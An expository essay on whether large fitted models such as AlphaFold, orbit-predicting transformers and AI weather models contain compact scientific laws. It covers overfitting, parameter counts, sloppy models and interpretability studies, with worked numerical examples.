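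In mathematics, a proof can confirm an explanation drawn from a fitted model. In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict an algebraic property of knots, called the signature, from their geometry. The predictions depended mainly on three of the geometric quantities. The mathematicians on the team combined these into a new quantity, the slope, and conjectured a simple relation between it and the signature. The first version was false for some knots, but they proved a corrected one, and the theorem does not depend on the network.

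None of the work described here reports a comparable success with AlphaFold. Nielsen said in 2023 that, as far as he knew, people had looked inside it only casually. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still calls the workings of AlphaFold and its open-source counterpart Boltz mysterious. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a toolkit for genome models, presents its sparse autoencoder as "an initial step" rather than a validated tool for discovery.

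### Finding only what the tools can show

A probe for methylation can find only methylation. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* describes a similar limitation in the search for motifs, short patterns in proteins that carry out particular functions. The standard database listed only about 350 motifs in 2025, and programs trained on that list tend to find more of the same kinds. MotifAE therefore uses a sparse autoencoder to search a protein model without labels.

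Searching without labels helps, but every tool still depends on assumptions about the form of the answer. Sparse autoencoders and Schut's method both rely on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a weighted sum of activities. Symbolic regression can find only formulas made from the operations its user allows. Lemos and colleagues allowed four, so if gravity had weakened as e^(−κr)/r², their program could at best have found an approximation.

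A wrong assumption in the analysis can make a network's method look messier than it is. After the success with addition, researchers looked for waves in networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number. They found waves of every frequency, which suggested that these networks used a more complicated method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the extra frequencies came from arranging the numbers in the order 1, 2, 3 and so on, which suits addition. The natural order for multiplication follows the successive powers of a suitable number. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, we can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. With the numbers in this order, a few clear frequencies appeared, because the network had turned multiplication into addition.

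This story is encouraging because the weights were there all along, and anyone with a better idea could analyse them again. The worry is that the idea came from number theory, which mathematicians worked out two centuries ago, while the right order for a model of the cell may depend on a theory that nobody has developed yet.

Naming the features adds a further limit. The work on Boltz uses language models to propose labels, because people can't easily tell what stretches of protein have in common, but these labels come from existing vocabulary. Schut and colleagues point out that a new concept may need a new word, and that describing it in familiar terms will make it sound like something people already knew.

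### Would digging have led from Ptolemy to Copernicus?

Patel's imaginary astronomers of 1500, who find only more epicycles in their network, face the same problem. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Nielsen suggested forcing the model through ever simpler versions. Patel replied that this might remove the least useful epicycles, but he doubted that gradient descent would ever swap the positions of the Earth and the Sun, because the swap wouldn't improve accuracy at first.

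The addition network is a partial answer to Patel. Gradient descent took it from what amounted to a list of memorised sums to a completely different method. Training also shrank the weights slightly at each step, which Nielsen describes as a mechanical Occam's razor. Nanda and colleagues found that the new, circular method grew gradually while the network was still getting new sums wrong, and that the shrinking later removed the memorised answers. Without the shrinking, the change didn't happen. A model can therefore reach a very different theory by small steps if the old and new methods can coexist while one replaces the other.

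But the circular method could produce the same answers with smaller weights, which gave it an advantage from the start. Copernicus's system had extra epicycles, so a penalty on complexity would have given the astronomers no reason to switch to it.

Symbolic regression can replace one formula with a completely different one in a single step. But Lemos and colleagues gave their program three-dimensional positions and told it to look for forces between bodies, while astronomers in 1500 had only directions in the sky as seen from a moving Earth. Most of what Copernicus and Newton contributed was already in the set-up. I think the better form of Patel's objection is that people can extract a law from a network once they know what kinds of quantity the law relates, but in the hardest cases they don't know this.

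Simplicity can't always settle which assumption to change, either. In the 1840s, Uranus was slightly away from where Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune near where he said it would be. Mercury was also out of place, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it doesn't exist, and explaining Mercury's orbit took a new theory, general relativity. Nielsen argues that nobody could have known beforehand whether to add a planet or change the theory, so science has to support people who start from different assumptions. Patel suggested doing the same with AI systems. Researchers could build different physics into several networks, extract a formula from each, and make observations where the formulas' predictions differ.

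## Do many parameters make a fit arbitrary?

Patel's imaginary astronomers could keep adding epicycles because enough epicycles will reproduce almost any path. Supporters of compact theories have a similar worry about AlphaFold. A model with 93 million adjustable numbers could perhaps have matched any data, in which case we would learn little from its match with the real data.

### Fermi's objection

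Physicists usually express this worry with a remark that Freeman Dyson heard from Enrico Fermi in the spring of 1953. Dyson (2004) recalls that he and his students at Cornell had calculated how mesons, a kind of short-lived particle, scatter off protons. Their results agreed well with Fermi's measurements, so Dyson went to Chicago to show him the graphs. Fermi hardly glanced at them and asked how many arbitrary parameters the calculations used. Dyson said four. Fermi replied that his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, used to say he could fit an elephant with four parameters, "and with five I can make him wiggle his trunk".

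Besides objecting to the number of parameters, Fermi told Dyson that his calculation had neither a clear physical picture nor a consistent mathematical theory behind it. The four parameters were cut-offs that the team had introduced to get results from the theory, and nothing in physics or mathematics justified them. Fermi turned out to be right. Mesons and protons consist of quarks, which nobody had proposed yet, and no theory that left out quarks could have been adequate.

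A good theory can have many more than four parameters. The Standard Model, today's theory of quarks and other particles, has at least 19. Physicists accept it because the same parameters have to fit thousands of different measurements.

### Drawing the elephant

Mayer, Khairy and Howard (2010), in *Drawing an elephant with four complex parameters*, took von Neumann literally. They treated the elephant's outline as the path of a moving point and wrote each of its coordinates as a Fourier series, a sum of sine and cosine waves whose frequencies are whole numbers. With the values listed in MDWiki's *Von Neumann's elephant*, and with the animal standing upright, the outline is

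x = −60 cos t + 30 sin t − 8 sin 2t + 10 sin 3t

y = 50 sin t + 18 sin 2t − 12 cos 3t + 14 cos 5t.

Mayer and colleagues paired the eight coefficients to make four complex numbers, each with a real and an imaginary part. A fifth complex number places the eye and moves the trunk. Jin and Yuan (2024), in *Fitting an Elephant with Four non-Zero Parameters*, object that the four complex numbers amount to eight ordinary parameters, or 20 if we include the coefficients that are zero. The zeros arguably should count, because Mayer and colleagues chose which coefficients to set to zero by analysing a picture of an elephant.

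Jin and Yuan drew an elephant's face with four non-zero coefficients and an average radius. They concede that without rules about which formulas are allowed, anyone could define an "elephant" curve with no parameters. The number of parameters therefore depends on how much information the formula already contains.

### Epicycles are Fourier terms

Ptolemy's epicycles work the same way as the elephant. We can describe a point in the plane by a complex number z. If the point moves around a circle of radius r and completes k turns in each period, its position is r e^(i(kt + φ)), where φ gives its starting angle. If a second circle rides on the first, we add a second term:

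z(t) = r₁e^(i(k₁t + φ₁)) + r₂e^(i(k₂t + φ₂)) + …

When the k's are whole numbers, this is a Fourier series for the path. Circles of radius 4 and 1 that turn at the same speed in opposite directions produce an ellipse, which extends 5 units from the centre where the radii point the same way and 3 units where they point in opposite directions. A circle of radius 9 with an epicycle of radius 1 that turns three times as fast in the opposite direction produces a square with rounded corners. With enough circles, we can come as close as we like to any continuous closed path.

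A good fit with unlimited epicycles would therefore not be evidence that planets move on circles carried by other circles. But astronomers needed only a few, and we can learn something about the planets' actual motion from how few they needed. Seen from the Sun, the orbit of Mars is almost exactly an off-centre circle with one epicycle about 5% as large, and the next epicycle would be only about 0.3% as large. Ptolemy's main epicycle for Mars reproduces the Earth's own motion around the Sun.

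### Ten readings and ten parameters

The danger of extra parameters is easiest to see when a fit is tested on new data. Suppose a spring is 10 centimetres long with no load and stretches by exactly 2 centimetres for every hundred grams. Someone who doesn't know this measures its length under loads of 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000 grams, with errors of up to half a centimetre. In this made-up example, the readings are 11.8, 13.6, 16.3, 18.1, 19.5, 22.4, 23.9, 25.7, 28.5 and 30.2 centimetres.

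The best straight line is 9.76 + 2.04 × load, with the load in hundreds of grams. It misses the readings by about 0.3 centimetres on average. A ninth-degree polynomial has ten coefficients, so it passes through all ten readings exactly. At new loads, the two models make these errors:

| Load (g) | True length (cm) | Error of the line (cm) | Error of the polynomial (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 13 | −0.17 | +1.58 |
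| 350 | 17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| 550 | 21 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| 750 | 25 | +0.09 | −0.54 |
| 950 | 29 | +0.17 | −1.35 |
| 1,100 | 32 | +0.24 | +165 |

The polynomial predicts that the spring will be almost two metres long under 1,100 grams. This prediction includes the error in each reading multiplied by a fixed number, which is 252 for the reading at 600 grams. That reading was 0.4 centimetres too high, which alone adds about a metre to the predicted length.

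The polynomial would have passed through any ten readings, so its perfect fit is no evidence that it is right. The line's fit is evidence because the line could have failed to fit. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn explain the theory behind this intuition in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026). The capacity of a class of models measures how flexibly the class can fit any possible sample. If the capacity is finite and there are enough data, then with high probability every model in the class does about as well on new cases as on the data. The lower the capacity, the stronger the guarantee. Capacity often grows with the number of parameters, but the two are not the same.

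### One parameter can store any data

In 2018 the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi published a formula with a single parameter that can fit any scatter plot. The idea behind it is simple. To store the values 0.27, 0.81 and 0.59, write their digits one after another:

θ = 0.278159.

The first two digits give the first value. To get the second, multiply by 100 and drop the whole part, which leaves 0.8159. To get the third, multiply the original number by 10,000 and do the same, which leaves 0.59.

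Piantadosi's formula does this with binary digits and a smooth function:

f(x) = sin²(2^(τx) arcsin √θ),

where x = 0, 1, 2 and so on numbers the data points, and τ is the number of binary digits for each. To see how it works, write θ as sin²(πu). The formula becomes

f(x) = sin²(π × 2^(τx) × u).

The function sin²(πv) doesn't change when v increases by a whole number, so only the part of 2^(τx)u after the point matters. In binary, multiplying by 2^τ moves the digits τ places to the left, so each step in x drops one block of τ digits and brings the next block to the front. To fit a set of values, we work out which block produces each value and join the blocks to make u.

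*Real numbers, data science and chaos* (Boué, 2019) uses the formula to reproduce animal shapes, small colour pictures and a recording of a man saying "Hello world". Boué calculates that fitting 1,000 points with eight binary digits each takes a parameter with about 2,400 decimal digits, while physicists know ε₀, the electric constant in Maxwell's equations, to about ten digits. The formula can't predict the next point, because its values have nothing to do with the data once the stored digits run out.

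A model with one parameter can thus be as arbitrary as the ninth-degree polynomial. Description length reveals this because it includes the digits of θ, which take up as much space as the data.

### Networks that can memorise

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that large networks can also fit anything but often predict well. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. One of their networks had about 1.65 million parameters for 50,000 training images. They trained it once with the correct labels and once with labels chosen at random:

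| Labels | Training images correct | New images correct |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 86% |
| Random | 100% | 10% |

The random labels had no relation to the images, so the network had to memorise them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. Training took only slightly longer than with the true labels. The network had the same number of parameters and fitted the training images perfectly in both cases, but only the fit to the true labels was useful for classifying new images.

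The experiment also shows why capacity can't explain the success with true labels. A network that can fit any labelling of the data has too much capacity for the classical guarantee to be informative, but that doesn't mean the network will fail.

### Why errors can fall again

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern they called double descent. As a model gets more parameters, its error on new cases first falls, then rises as the model starts to overfit. The error peaks when the model has about enough parameters to fit the training data exactly, and falls again as more are added. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) points out that physicists had found the same pattern by 1989.

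A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose we fit n readings with a weighted sum of d inputs, and the inputs are independent random numbers from the same bell curve. If σ² is the variance of the errors in the readings, these errors add on average

σ² × d/(n − d − 1)

to the squared error of a new prediction, provided that d is less than n − 1. If d is greater than n + 1, infinitely many choices of weights fit the readings exactly. Suppose we pick the choice with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is also where gradient descent ends up if all the weights start at zero. Then the errors in the readings add

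σ² × n/(d − n − 1).

For 20 readings, this gives:

| Number of weights | Squared error due to noise (in units of σ²) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 1.1 |
| 18 | 18 |
| 22 | 20 |
| 40 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 0.11 |

With 20 weights, there is only one exact fit, even if it requires very large weights. With 200, the exact fit with the smallest weights spreads the error in each reading over many weights, and the effects of these errors mostly cancel in new cases. But the same spreading weakens any real pattern in the readings, so extra weights help only if enough of the pattern remains, which depends on the data and on which exact fit the training method picks.

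### Preferring some fits to others

A learning method's tendency to prefer some functions over others when the data allow several is its inductive bias. One way to build it in is to rule functions out, for example by allowing only straight lines. Wilson recommends a soft inductive bias instead, which allows every function but makes some more costly. For a polynomial with coefficients w₀, w₁, w₂ and so on, we could minimise

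(sum of squared misses) + γ⁰w₀² + γ¹w₁² + γ²w₂² + …,

with γ greater than 1. High powers cost more, so the polynomial uses them only when they improve the fit enough. In Wilson's tests, a fifteenth-degree polynomial with a penalty of this kind did at least as well as both a quadratic and an ordinary fifteenth-degree polynomial, whatever the amount of data and the shape of the true curve.

Wilson thinks neural networks have a similar preference even without an added penalty, and that larger networks often have a stronger one. He cites an experiment in which researchers repeatedly set a network's weights at random until they fit the training data. The resulting networks were competitive on new data with networks trained in the ordinary way. This suggests that, at least in such cases, most settings that fit real data also predict well.

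Wilson also uses a theorem that applies to individual models. Suppose we choose a code for models before seeing the data, and the trained model takes K bits in that code. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ error on training data + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where n is the number of training examples. If a network fits 50,000 images perfectly and we can compress it to 1,400 bits, we can be 95% confident that it gets at most 10% of new images wrong. The network in the random-label experiment takes about 53 million bits at full precision, for which the theorem guarantees nothing. But many trained networks compress well, and Wilson cites a refined bound that limits the error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6% on CIFAR-10. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels can't be compressed below about 166,000 bits, the information in the labels, and then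 the bound is above 100%.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to explanations of this kind. They argue that the classical theory has a theorem connecting the simplicity of a whole class of models with good predictions, while newer accounts call some property of an individual model simplicity and then rely on the good reputation of Occam's razor. Wilson would answer that his bound is such a theorem. But the bound holds for any code we fix in advance, including one that gives wildly bending curves short descriptions, so it doesn't explain why networks with short descriptions in our usual codes can fit photographs of cats and ships. That depends on the photographs as well as the networks, so Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that something remains unexplained. Wilson's bound can still show that a particular fit is very unlikely to be luck.

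A preference for simple functions can also make a network rely on a misleading feature. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) compares training with finding the shortest two-part description of the data. With little data, a simple shortcut, such as looking for snow to recognise wolves, gives the shortest description. A more complicated feature shortens the total only when there are enough examples for it to save more bits in describing the data than it adds to the description of the model. On a partly artificial benchmark, real networks switched between features in the order the theory predicted.

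### Sloppy models

Some models predict well even though the data barely constrain most of their parameters. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta, Sethna and colleagues, 2015) calls such models sloppy.

Their standard example is a mixture of decaying substances. Suppose we start with one unit each of two substances that decay at rates a and b, and our instrument measures only the total:

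y(t) = e^(−at) + e^(−bt).

| Rates per hour | After 1 hour | After 2 hours | After 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.669 | 0.226 | 0.077 |
| 1.1 and 1.3 | 0.605 | 0.185 | 0.057 |
| 1.1 and 1.1 | 0.666 | 0.222 | 0.074 |

Raising both rates by 0.1 clearly changes the total, but raising one and lowering the other changes it by less than 0.005, because the changes nearly cancel. With an instrument accurate to 0.01, we could learn the average rate fairly well but couldn't tell whether the two rates differ. We could still predict the total at, say, two and a half hours.

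To measure this in larger models, researchers calculate how much each prediction yᵢ changes when each parameter changes slightly, and combine the results in the Fisher information matrix:

gⱼₖ = Σᵢ (∂yᵢ/∂θⱼ)(∂yᵢ/∂θₖ).

The eigenvectors of this matrix are combinations of parameters, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly the predictions respond to that combination. Combinations with large eigenvalues are called stiff and those with small ones sloppy. For the two substances, the eigenvalues are about 0.36 and 0.0013. The square root of their ratio is about 17, so moving both rates together changes the predictions about 17 times as much as moving them apart by the same distance.

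In many models with dozens of parameters, from biochemistry to insect flight, each eigenvalue is smaller than the one before by a roughly constant factor, so a few combinations of parameters control almost everything the model predicts. One model of how cells respond to a growth signal has 29 equations and 48 parameters. Researchers simplified it by repeatedly finding the sloppiest combination, pushing it to an extreme where it no longer mattered, and refitting the rest. The simplified model has 6 equations and 12 parameters, but it fits the same data and makes the same predictions. One of the new parameters combines seven of the old ones.

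### Why there are compact theories at all

Transtrum and colleagues think this also explains why people can understand a complicated world. One of their examples is diffusion, the way a drop of ink spreads in water. Two particles that hop along a line can follow different rules. At each step, the first moves one place left, moves one place right or stays put, with equal probability. The second usually stays put, but it can also move one or two places in either direction, and each of these four moves has a probability of 1/15. The variance of a single step is 2/3 for both.

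After one step, the first particle has a 33% probability of still being at its starting point and the second has a 73% probability, so the two rules would be easy to tell apart. After 150 steps, the probability of being at the starting point is 4.0% for each, and they follow nearly the same bell curve. Only the average and variance of the hops still matter. The diffusion equation is compact because it needs only these and the number of particles. *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013) argues that large-scale theories in physics work for the same reason that sloppy models in other sciences can predict.

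The argument makes it much less surprising that simple theories of complicated things exist, but it has limits. *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021) points out that whether a model is sloppy depends on which predictions someone cares about. A biological model stops being sloppy if researchers design experiments to measure its parameters one at a time. Transtrum and colleagues also wonder whether scientists choose subjects in which they can already see patterns. Sloppiness explains why a few numbers can be enough, but part of the appeal of Maxwell's theory is how its equations constrain each other, and sloppiness doesn't imply constraints such as λ = μ₀ε₀.

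Neural networks have a similar range of stiff and sloppy parameter combinations. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) notes that when a network has more parameters than examples, the data do not constrain some combinations at all. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes part of this pattern to the data, which also vary mostly in a few directions.

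*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, October 2026) connected this with memorisation. The researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10 and on 500 images of noise with random labels, which it had to memorise. When they kept only the 45 stiffest combinations of weights in the first layer, the network still recognised the real photographs almost as well as before, but it got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In that layer, what the network had learned about photographs was mostly in stiff combinations, while much of what it had memorised was in sloppy ones. The researchers couldn't separate the two in the last layer.

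### What "arbitrary" can mean

Someone who calls a fit arbitrary may mean that the model could have fitted any data, that the data don't determine its parameters, or that its individual parameters have no meaning. A fit can be arbitrary in one of these senses but not in the others.

Large models differ in whether they could have fitted any data they were given. Meta trained Llama 3.1, the 70-billion-parameter model behind Centaur, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At 16 bits each, its parameters hold about 1.1 trillion bits. A random text of 15 trillion tokens would contain about 255 trillion bits, so the model could not have memorised one. AlphaFold's weights at full precision take up more bits than the angles in its training structures, so it might have memorised them, judging by size alone. Its success with new proteins in the CASP contests is evidence that it did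 more than memorise, whereas nobody has tested the elephant curve on new data.

The data usually don't determine the individual weights of a large network, so the network is easy to vary in Deutsch's sense, at least along its sloppy combinations. This matters little for predictions that depend on the stiff combinations, but it matters more for understanding the mechanism. In *Simulating is not always understanding*, Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026) compare two models of the cell division cycle in frog embryos. One has 13 free parameters and the other has 3, because it replaces part of the chemistry with a response that experimenters had measured directly. Both produce nearly the same rhythm. In the larger model, many different rates of making and breaking down a key protein can give a 40-minute cycle, because other parameters compensate, so you can't infer much about the true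 rates from the right rhythm. Gelens and colleagues conclude that a model can be trustworthy for forecasting and still uninformative about causes.

Most single weights in today's large models also have no known meaning, although some combinations do, such as the angles in the network that learned to add. The number of parameters doesn't determine whether they have a meaning, either. The Standard Model's 19 parameters include the masses of the electron and the quarks, while Piantadosi's single θ only encodes a list of data.

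So AlphaFold's parameter count alone does not show that its fit is arbitrary. Fermi's other complaint, that Dyson lacked a clear physical picture, is harder to answer. Dyson's calculations matched the measurements even though his theory did not include quarks.

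## Does an accurate predictor contain the underlying law?

Supporters of compact theories suspect that many large fitted models, like Dyson's meson calculations, are accurate but wrong about what produces the data. Biohub's researchers, by contrast, expect good predictors to learn the underlying rules.

Planetary motion is a good test case, because physicists know the law and because astronomers could predict the planets accurately before anyone knew it. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus:

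r = p/(1 + e cos θ).

Here r is the planet's distance from the Sun, θ is the angle it has moved through since its closest approach, p sets the size of the orbit, and e sets how stretched it is. Kepler also found how a planet's speed changes along the ellipse, so he could calculate its position on any date without using a force. Newton later derived the ellipses from his law of gravitation, which applies far more widely. A network that predicts orbits might therefore contain something like Newton's law, something like Kepler's, or neither.

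### Ten million solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on orbits from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. They gave the network the planets' successive positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins about two million kilometres wide, so the network could pick the next position from a list, as a language model picks the next word.

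The network's predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (R² > 0.9999). Its average squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets don't move.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network, training it a little further to predict the force on a planet instead of its next position. For our own solar system, they supplied the correct force at 1% of the points and had the network predict the rest. They scaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was 1, which cancels the masses and leaves only the effect of distance. For example, the force on Mercury at its farthest from the Sun should be 43% of the largest force on it. The network predicted the forces poorly. A simple program did well by taking the true masses, positions and velocities and copying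 the forces from the two most similar known cases.

A larger test used about 10,000 simulated systems. Vafa and colleagues took five samples of the network's force predictions and ran a symbolic regression on each, as Lemos and colleagues had done with their network. The right answer was m₁m₂/r². The search returned these formulas:

| Sample | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] ÷ (1/r + m₂) |
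| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^(m₂))) |

Three of the five ignore distance altogether. For the simple program's predictions, the same search returned Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues may overstate their result when they conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The samples were random, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. When no short formula fits, a search can easily return a different bad one each time. The result shows that the network's forces don't follow any short law, which still counts against the idea that it learned the underlying one.

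The larger test was arguably unfair, because a planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its own mass, so nobody could calculate the force from the orbit alone. The researchers partly dealt with this by supplying two correct forces for each test system. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably and their motion reveals the masses. The best formula for that network's forces was m₁/eʳ, which at least weakens with distance but isn't close to Newton's law.

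Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on orbits. Each orbit had 450 positions and came with ten force values, which were not labelled as forces. The models mostly predicted the remaining force values badly. All three could have stated Newton's law, so a model can store a law as text without applying it to unlabelled numbers. Newer language models might well do better.

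### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one of the quantities that can be calculated from the state of a solar system (its masses, positions and velocities). Vafa and colleagues developed a test called an inductive bias probe to find out whether the network uses the state at all. The test looks for tendencies in how a network generalizes from a few examples.

In one of their simpler cases, a counter starts on the first of five squares in a row and can move right, move left or stay. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both leave it on the second square. The researchers trained networks to continue such sequences, and the networks always chose a legal move. They then gave each square a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled sequences, and looked at the labels it gave to other sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of random labels.

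A network that keeps track of the square should give the same label to any two sequences that end on the same square. Over many sets of labels, it should also treat different squares differently. Vafa and colleagues scored networks on both properties, with 1 for perfect and 0 for no better than chance. The transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same square alike and 0.68 for telling squares apart. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Both networks had predicted perfectly, so their predictions alone could not have revealed this difference.

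For the orbits, the researchers replaced the labels with weighted sums of the quantities in the state. The network often gave similar answers for solar systems in very different states and different answers for systems in nearly the same state.

The probe can only test for a state that researchers have already proposed, so a low score doesn't tell them what the network uses instead. Vafa and colleagues found a partial answer for the board game Othello. Their transformer almost always chose legal moves but tended to confuse different boards that had the same legal moves. This makes sense for a network that had only needed to predict which move could come next.

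A network with a low score can still have learned something about the state. The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.62 at telling boards apart, while one that had never trained on the game scored 0.84. But when both learned to identify which player had more pieces, the trained one was right 96% of the time and the other 75%, so training had clearly taught it something useful about the board. The probe measures how readily a network uses the state when it has few examples. That matters to scientists who want to apply a model to new problems, but it doesn't cover everything the network contains.

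### A network that finds ellipses and one that finds forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. Training starts with an unrelated list of random numbers for each bin, so the network has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. When they examined the trained network, they could recover a bin's position from its numbers with an R² of only 0.86. In these numbers, a circular orbit looked like four blurry clouds. It is hard to calculate a force that depends on distance when positions are represented this imprecisely.

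They therefore trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves. At first, small errors built up until the simulated planets fell into the star or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training solved this by teaching the network to handle imperfect input. With the best settings, these networks predicted orbits better than networks that used bins, regardless of the amount of training data.

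Liu and colleagues then used probes to look for two kinds of quantity inside the networks. One was the force on the planet. The other was the shape of its ellipse, such as its length, width and direction. What they found depended on how many past positions the network received:

| Past positions | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

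The network encoded Kepler's ellipse much more precisely than Newton's force when it received a long history of positions, but the reverse was true when it received only two.

A short calculation shows why two positions can be enough. Over a short time step Δ,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δ² × acceleration,

and Newton's law gives the acceleration as −GM**r**/r³. The simulations used GM = 1 and Δ = 0.2. Suppose a planet on a circle of radius 1 was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). Its acceleration is (−1, 0), so the formula puts it next at

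(2 − 0.980 − 0.040, 0 + 0.199) = (0.980, 0.199),

which is right to three decimal places.

The network that encoded ellipses nevertheless made better predictions, especially many steps ahead. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its resistance to noise. The formula above doubles any error in the current position and adds the error in the previous one at its original size. If both errors are typically of size s, the error in the next position is about √(2² + 1²) ≈ 2.2 times s, and it carries into every later step. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out most of the errors. A scientist choosing between the two networks by accuracy would therefore have picked the one that encoded Newton's force less well.

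This is a serious problem for the idea that better prediction leads to deeper laws, at least for data of this kind. The accurate network did contain a law, since Kepler's ellipse is compact and correctly describes the orbit of a lone planet, but it was the less general law.

Liu and colleagues speculate that the force network would do better in situations very different from its training. There is some reason to doubt this, because every star in their simulations had the same mass, which is why two positions were enough. If the star were twice as heavy, you would need a third position to detect the stronger pull, and the network accepts only two. Newton's formula would handle the heavier star with a new value for its mass.

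The probes also show only that the force can be read from the network's activity. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers would have to alter that activity and see whether the predictions change, as Nanda and colleagues did when they removed waves from the addition network. Liu and colleagues had to know about forces before they could look for them, but they built in much less physics than Lemos and colleagues did. In most of physics, the immediate past is enough to determine what happens next, so researchers could try the same assumption on a system whose law they don't know.

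### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather makes it easier to test whether a network can go beyond its training, because researchers can leave the strongest storms out of the data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this with FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). FourCastNet predicts the global atmosphere a few hours ahead and repeats the step to forecast further ahead. They trained five networks on each of five versions of the weather records from 1979 to 2015.

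One version of the training data was complete. Another left out every moment at which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. A control version left out a random quarter but kept the strong storms. The researchers then tested the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, in which the pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

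Hurricane Lee, in 2023, was typical. Almost all the forecasts from networks trained with strong storms reached Category 5. The networks trained without them predicted a moderate Category 3 storm, with pressure never below 980 hPa in the five days, and nothing in their forecasts indicated that they were wrong. When started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken. They were as good as the others at forecasting ordinary global weather and the paths of cyclones, so the usual tests of accuracy would not have exposed the problem.

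Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical balance. Some distance above the surface, the wind V that circles a cyclone should satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where r is the distance from the centre, Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and f depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. For a wind of 50 metres per second, 50 kilometres from the centre and 20° north of the equator, the right side is 0.0525 metres per second squared. The surface of equal pressure must therefore rise about 5.4 metres per kilometre away from the centre. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance, even when its training had included every storm. The full version therefore forecast strong cyclones fairly well without respecting one of the main laws that govern them.

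The networks did better when the researchers removed strong cyclones in only one ocean from the training data. FourCastNet trained without strong western Pacific cyclones could still forecast them to some extent, and for 3 of the 13 test storms it did about as well as the version trained on the full data. It had presumably learned from strong cyclones in other oceans.

A later paper, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), calls this ability translocation and distinguishes it from extrapolating from weaker storms. It examines the April 2024 flood in Dubai, when an average of 60 millimetres of rain fell over the area around the city in 12 hours. The highest value for that area in the training data was 33 millimetres. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead.

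GraphCast's training data included similar storms elsewhere with as much rain or more, so its forecast for Dubai was less of an extrapolation than it appears. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the model on altered data in which no such storm outside the Dubai area produced more than 30 millimetres. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai then dropped to slightly above 30 millimetres, although it still predicted the winds and pressures correctly.

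The experiment supports translocation, but it is weaker evidence against extrapolation. GraphCast was trained on altered records in which such storms never produced more than 30 millimetres of rain, however much moisture they carried. A meteorologist who trusted those records would also have forecast too little rain. Leaving the strong storms out of the training data, as the cyclone study did, is a fairer test because it doesn't train the model on false records.

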